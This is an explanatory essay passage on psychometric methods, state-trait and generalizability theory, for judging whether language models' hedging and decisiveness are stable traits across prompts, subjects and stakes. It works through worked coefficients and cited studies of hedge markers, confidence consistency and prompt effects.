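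Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, since someone who seems anxious in an interview may be an anxious person or may just dislike interviews. State–trait theory gives the two possibilities separate definitions. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015), in *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised*, define both in terms of probability, so that researchers can estimate them from data. In the notation of *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, with the subscripts left out, a person's state is the score Y that we would expect from person P in situation S, and the trait is the score we would expect from that person whatever the situation:

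state: τ = E(Y | P, S)

trait: ξ = E(Y | P).

The state minus the trait is the situation's effect on the score, and the observed score minus the state is measurement error. Suppose Y is how decisive a reply sounds, from 0 to 1. A model averages 0.80 over all situations and 0.70 when someone is labelling medicine, and one of its labelling replies scores 0.60. Its trait is 0.80 and its state is 0.70, so the situation's effect is −0.10 and the measurement error is also −0.10.

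*Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* divides the variance of the scores in the same way. Consistency is the share due to the trait, and occasion-specificity is the share due to the situation, including differences in how people respond to it. The two shares add up to reliability, so a score can be highly reliable even when most of its variance is due to the situation.

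Generalizability theory approaches the same problem through test design. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, ask how well a set of observations lets us infer a "universe" score. This score is roughly a person's average over every observation the investigator would have accepted as equally good, according to a passage from Cronbach and colleagues that Shavelson and Webb (1981) quote in *Generalizability Theory*.

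One of Shavelson and Webb's examples closely resembles the prompting problem. Two interviewers questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the anxiety that came out in the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84. The variance from the two interviewers getting different pictures of the same survivor was nearly as large, at 1.82. The generalizability coefficient, which is 1 for perfect scores, was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater and 0.56 with two of each. More careful rating would have helped little, because much of the error came from who asked the questions.

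Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module, gives the rule for working out how much a larger test would help. Divide each source of error by the number of conditions that the test averages over. For models tested in n situations with r repeats in each, the coefficient is

(variance between models) / [(variance between models) + (model-by-situation variance) / n + (residual variance) / (nr)].

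Suppose the decisiveness scores of many models have a variance of 0.040 between models, so that models typically differ from the average by 0.20. The model-by-situation variance, which arises because some models become firmer in situations where others become more guarded, is 0.030. The residual variance, from differences between repeated replies, is 0.050. Ten repeats in one situation give

0.040 / (0.040 + 0.030 + 0.005) = 0.53,

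and five situations with ten repeats in each give

0.040 / (0.040 + 0.006 + 0.001) = 0.85.

The larger test also has five times as many replies, but that isn't why it does better.

| Situations | Repeats in each | Replies per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.57 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.96 |

Repeating one prompt can't raise the coefficient above 0.57, however many repeats are run, because repetition doesn't reduce the model-by-situation variance. This limit is easy to miss because the repeated scores are highly reliable. The average of ten replies in one situation has a total variance of 0.075, of which 0.040 comes from the trait and 0.030 from the situation. In state–trait terms, its consistency is 0.53, its occasion-specificity is 0.40, and its reliability is 0.93. An evaluator who ran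 the same prompt again next week would get almost the same ranking of models and might believe she had measured their dispositions.

Brennan gives the example of a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters. The coefficient is 0.74 if the investigator wants to generalise to other prompts and 0.88 if she intends always to use the same three. In the second case, she has no basis for saying how the writers would do on different prompts.

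These coefficients describe differences between models, so if all models were equally decisive, the coefficient would be 0 however steady each one was. When applied to raw decisiveness, they also don't capture a stable response to stakes. If every model hedged more at high stakes by the same amount, the ranking and the coefficient wouldn't change. If only some did, the difference would count as error, even though each model might be following a constant rule.

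The remedy is to treat low and high stakes as distinct situations, each with its own trait level. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain how to do this for people. In their example, 425 participants completed a personality questionnaire twice, about 11 days apart, each time describing themselves both in everyday life and online. The model they describe estimates one lasting level of negative emotion for each person in everyday life and another online, and the difference between the two can itself be stable.

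An evaluator can do the same with the gap between a model's decisiveness at high and low stakes, comparing replies in which the model was equally sure. Suppose she measures this gap for medicine labels, wheel nuts, tax deadlines, food allergies and ladder safety. One model's gaps are −0.20, −0.18, −0.22, −0.21 and −0.19. Another's are −0.55, 0.05, −0.40, 0.00 and −0.10. Both average −0.20, but she could predict how the model will answer a question about gas boilers only from the first set.

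Shavelson and Webb also warn that estimates of the variances are unstable in samples of the usual size, which they call the theory's Achilles heel. This is a serious problem for research on language models, where a study may include only five or ten models.

### What a missing hedge reveals

A threshold measured on one subject is of little use on another if the model's words change meaning between the two. Liu and Cohan tested for such changes in May 2026 with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences and was 90%, 80% and 70% sure of them, "probably" stood for 80% for that model on that task. The figure didn't have to match what people mean by the word, so a model that consistently wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure would have done well.

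They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker with its own average confidence. This let them ask whether a flat answer indicates a definite level of confidence, instead of assuming that it indicates certainty.

The markers were fairly dependable within a task. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's averages to predict its confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average. When they applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what GPT-5's wording meant on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another by about 26 points. Task difficulty seems to explain some of this, since for GPT-5 and several other models a given marker tended to go with lower confidence on datasets where the model was less accurate.

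The ranking of markers by confidence was more consistent across datasets than their confidence values were, but mostly because of the unhedged case. The table shows how closely the ranking on one dataset matched the ranking on another, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | All markers | Without the unhedged case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
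| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The presence of a hedge carried much more stable information than the choice of hedge in every model shown here except the smallest Qwen model. This is a reason to test the effect of stakes by counting flat and hedged answers rather than by scoring "I think" as slightly surer than "possibly". If a model changed from "probably" to "perhaps" when the user mentioned a child, the evaluator couldn't assume that the model uses "perhaps" to express less confidence.

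A flat answer may not stand for the same confidence everywhere. A marker can stay at the top of the ranking while its value falls from 95% on easy questions to 75% on hard ones. This is another reason to compare answers to the same questions in different frames. The prompt in this study also told models to use a hedge when they were uncertain, so leaving one out means more here than in ordinary conversation.

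Some newer models had smaller errors, but this is weak evidence of stable wording if a model's markers all stand for nearly the same confidence. Such markers can't shift much between tasks, as with the random hedger. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 within tasks to 0.12 across them, but the spread of its markers was just 8% of their average, compared with 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranking of Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers also matched poorly from one dataset to the next, at 0.32.

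### Whether measured traits carry over to new situations

Pal and colleagues, whose betting experiment found that models often bet against their own estimates, also tested whether a link between confidence and behaviour still holds when the subject changes. They told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A model with a sensible policy should keep answers more often when it is more confident in them. The researchers scored this from −1 to 1. A score of −1 means the model gives up its answers more readily as its confidence rises, and 1 means greater confidence always goes with greater firmness.

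| Type of question | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what code does | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Short factual questions | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o behaved much the same way in all four subjects. An evaluator who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other three subjects would have wrongly predicted its behavior on graduate-level science. The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. On the short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they estimated confidence from repeated answers and −0.89 when they used token probabilities, so it followed a fairly consistent policy by the first measure and almost the reverse by the second.

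Asking a model about its character is even less dependable. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave two psychological questionnaires to 12 open models, with three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. It reports a dissociation between the models' answers and their behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the probabilities with which models generate text as a stand-in for behaviour. It also criticises other studies because many of their behavioural tasks closely resemble questionnaires or have no proven connection to the trait being measured. The size of the gap between self-reports and behaviour may therefore be uncertain. Still, if a model says it would take more care over a child's medicine, that claim needs to be checked against its behaviour.

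*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared five models' preferences among 15 outcomes, using five instruments and five repeats. Only 2.7% of the variance came from preferences that a model kept across instruments, while 18.6% came from preferences that a model showed on one instrument but not on others. By Brennan's rule, even unlimited repeats with a single instrument would give a coefficient of about 0.12, and an evaluator would need nearly 30 instruments to reach 0.80.

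Safety scores may not be much better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four benchmarks, each with four scaffolds (the software in which a developer embeds a model). The coefficient was 0.25, and about 59% of the variance came from differences in how models ranked across benchmarks. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the coefficient to a projected 0.51. But the 95% interval for the 0.25 estimate ran from 0 to 0.88, which bears out Shavelson and Webb's warning. The models' safety scores could be highly consistent or not consistent at all.

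Neither study measured hedging, and a threshold for flat assertion might carry over better than a preference or a safety score. Liu and Cohan's results give some reason to hope that the basic difference between hedged and unhedged answers carries over, but there is no comparable estimate of how a model's hedging changes with the stakes.

### Whether a model has a character apart from its prompt

Some evidence supports a more radical objection, that models have no stable disposition. A few lines in the system prompt can make the same model play a cautious pharmacist or a brash quiz host. Tests of how readily a model asserts things might then measure only the role it is playing, rather than an assertion threshold of its own.

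*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, which look for a property, such as truthfulness, along one direction in a model's internal activity. Differences between the seven models studied accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the measured values. The researchers used 36 versions of the text surrounding each test item, and the models responded to these versions very differently. With unlimited items but the same surrounding texts, the coefficient would approach only 0.021.

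One reply is that people vary a great deal too. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, reviews research showing that people differ widely in how they respond to the same set of situations, even in anxiety and the main personality traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites work in which stable differences between people typically make up 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express such traits. Its own analysis of Reddit posts, as summarised in *Personas Are Not People* (2026), found that 72% to 74% of the variation was within persons. Psychologists still attribute stable traits to people despite this variation, describing a trait as a distribution of states around a stable level. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes describing models' traits in the same way, using both the average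 and the spread of repeated runs.

This reply counters the claim that variation rules out a trait, but it doesn't show that models have traits as strong as people's. Shares of 0.8% or 2.7% are far below 20%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since adding more kinds of prompt to a study usually lowers the share the model accounts for. But the difference is large, and prompts can affect models in ways that situations rarely affect people, since one instruction can change how a chatbot answers all its users for months.

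The probe study's own results offer a better answer to the radical version of the objection. If the number of versions of the surrounding text grew without limit while the number of items stayed the same, the coefficient would approach 0.541. Something about the model therefore persists across prompts, but an evaluator who used only one prompt would almost certainly miss it.

Prompts also don't always make models more changeable. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* found that models given a persona failed to track how context changes people, and called them "state-blind". Another study cited in *Personas Are Not People* found that models expressed the same personality prompt differently in four conversational settings. Both findings can be true, because a model's behaviour may change between settings without changing as a person's would. A model told to act as a careful pharmacist might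 hedge equally with the quiz player and the parent, but hedge less with both in a long conversation.

For most practical purposes, the best reply is to test the model and the company's system prompt together. A parent using the company's chatbot talks to that combination, which can have a stable disposition even if the model alone doesn't. In Brennan's terms, the system prompt becomes fixed, while the users, subjects and wordings continue to vary. The limitation he describes also applies here, because the result holds only for that system prompt and the company would have to repeat the test after rewriting it.

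To attribute the disposition to the model itself, an evaluator would have to run the whole test under several system prompts and treat them as another source of variation. If the gap in decisiveness between high and low stakes stays near −0.20 whether the system prompt describes a general assistant, a pharmacy helpline or a homework tutor, it is reasonable to say that the model responds to stakes. If the gap is −0.45 for the helpline and zero for the tutor, whether the model hedges more at high stakes depends largely on the prompts developers write.
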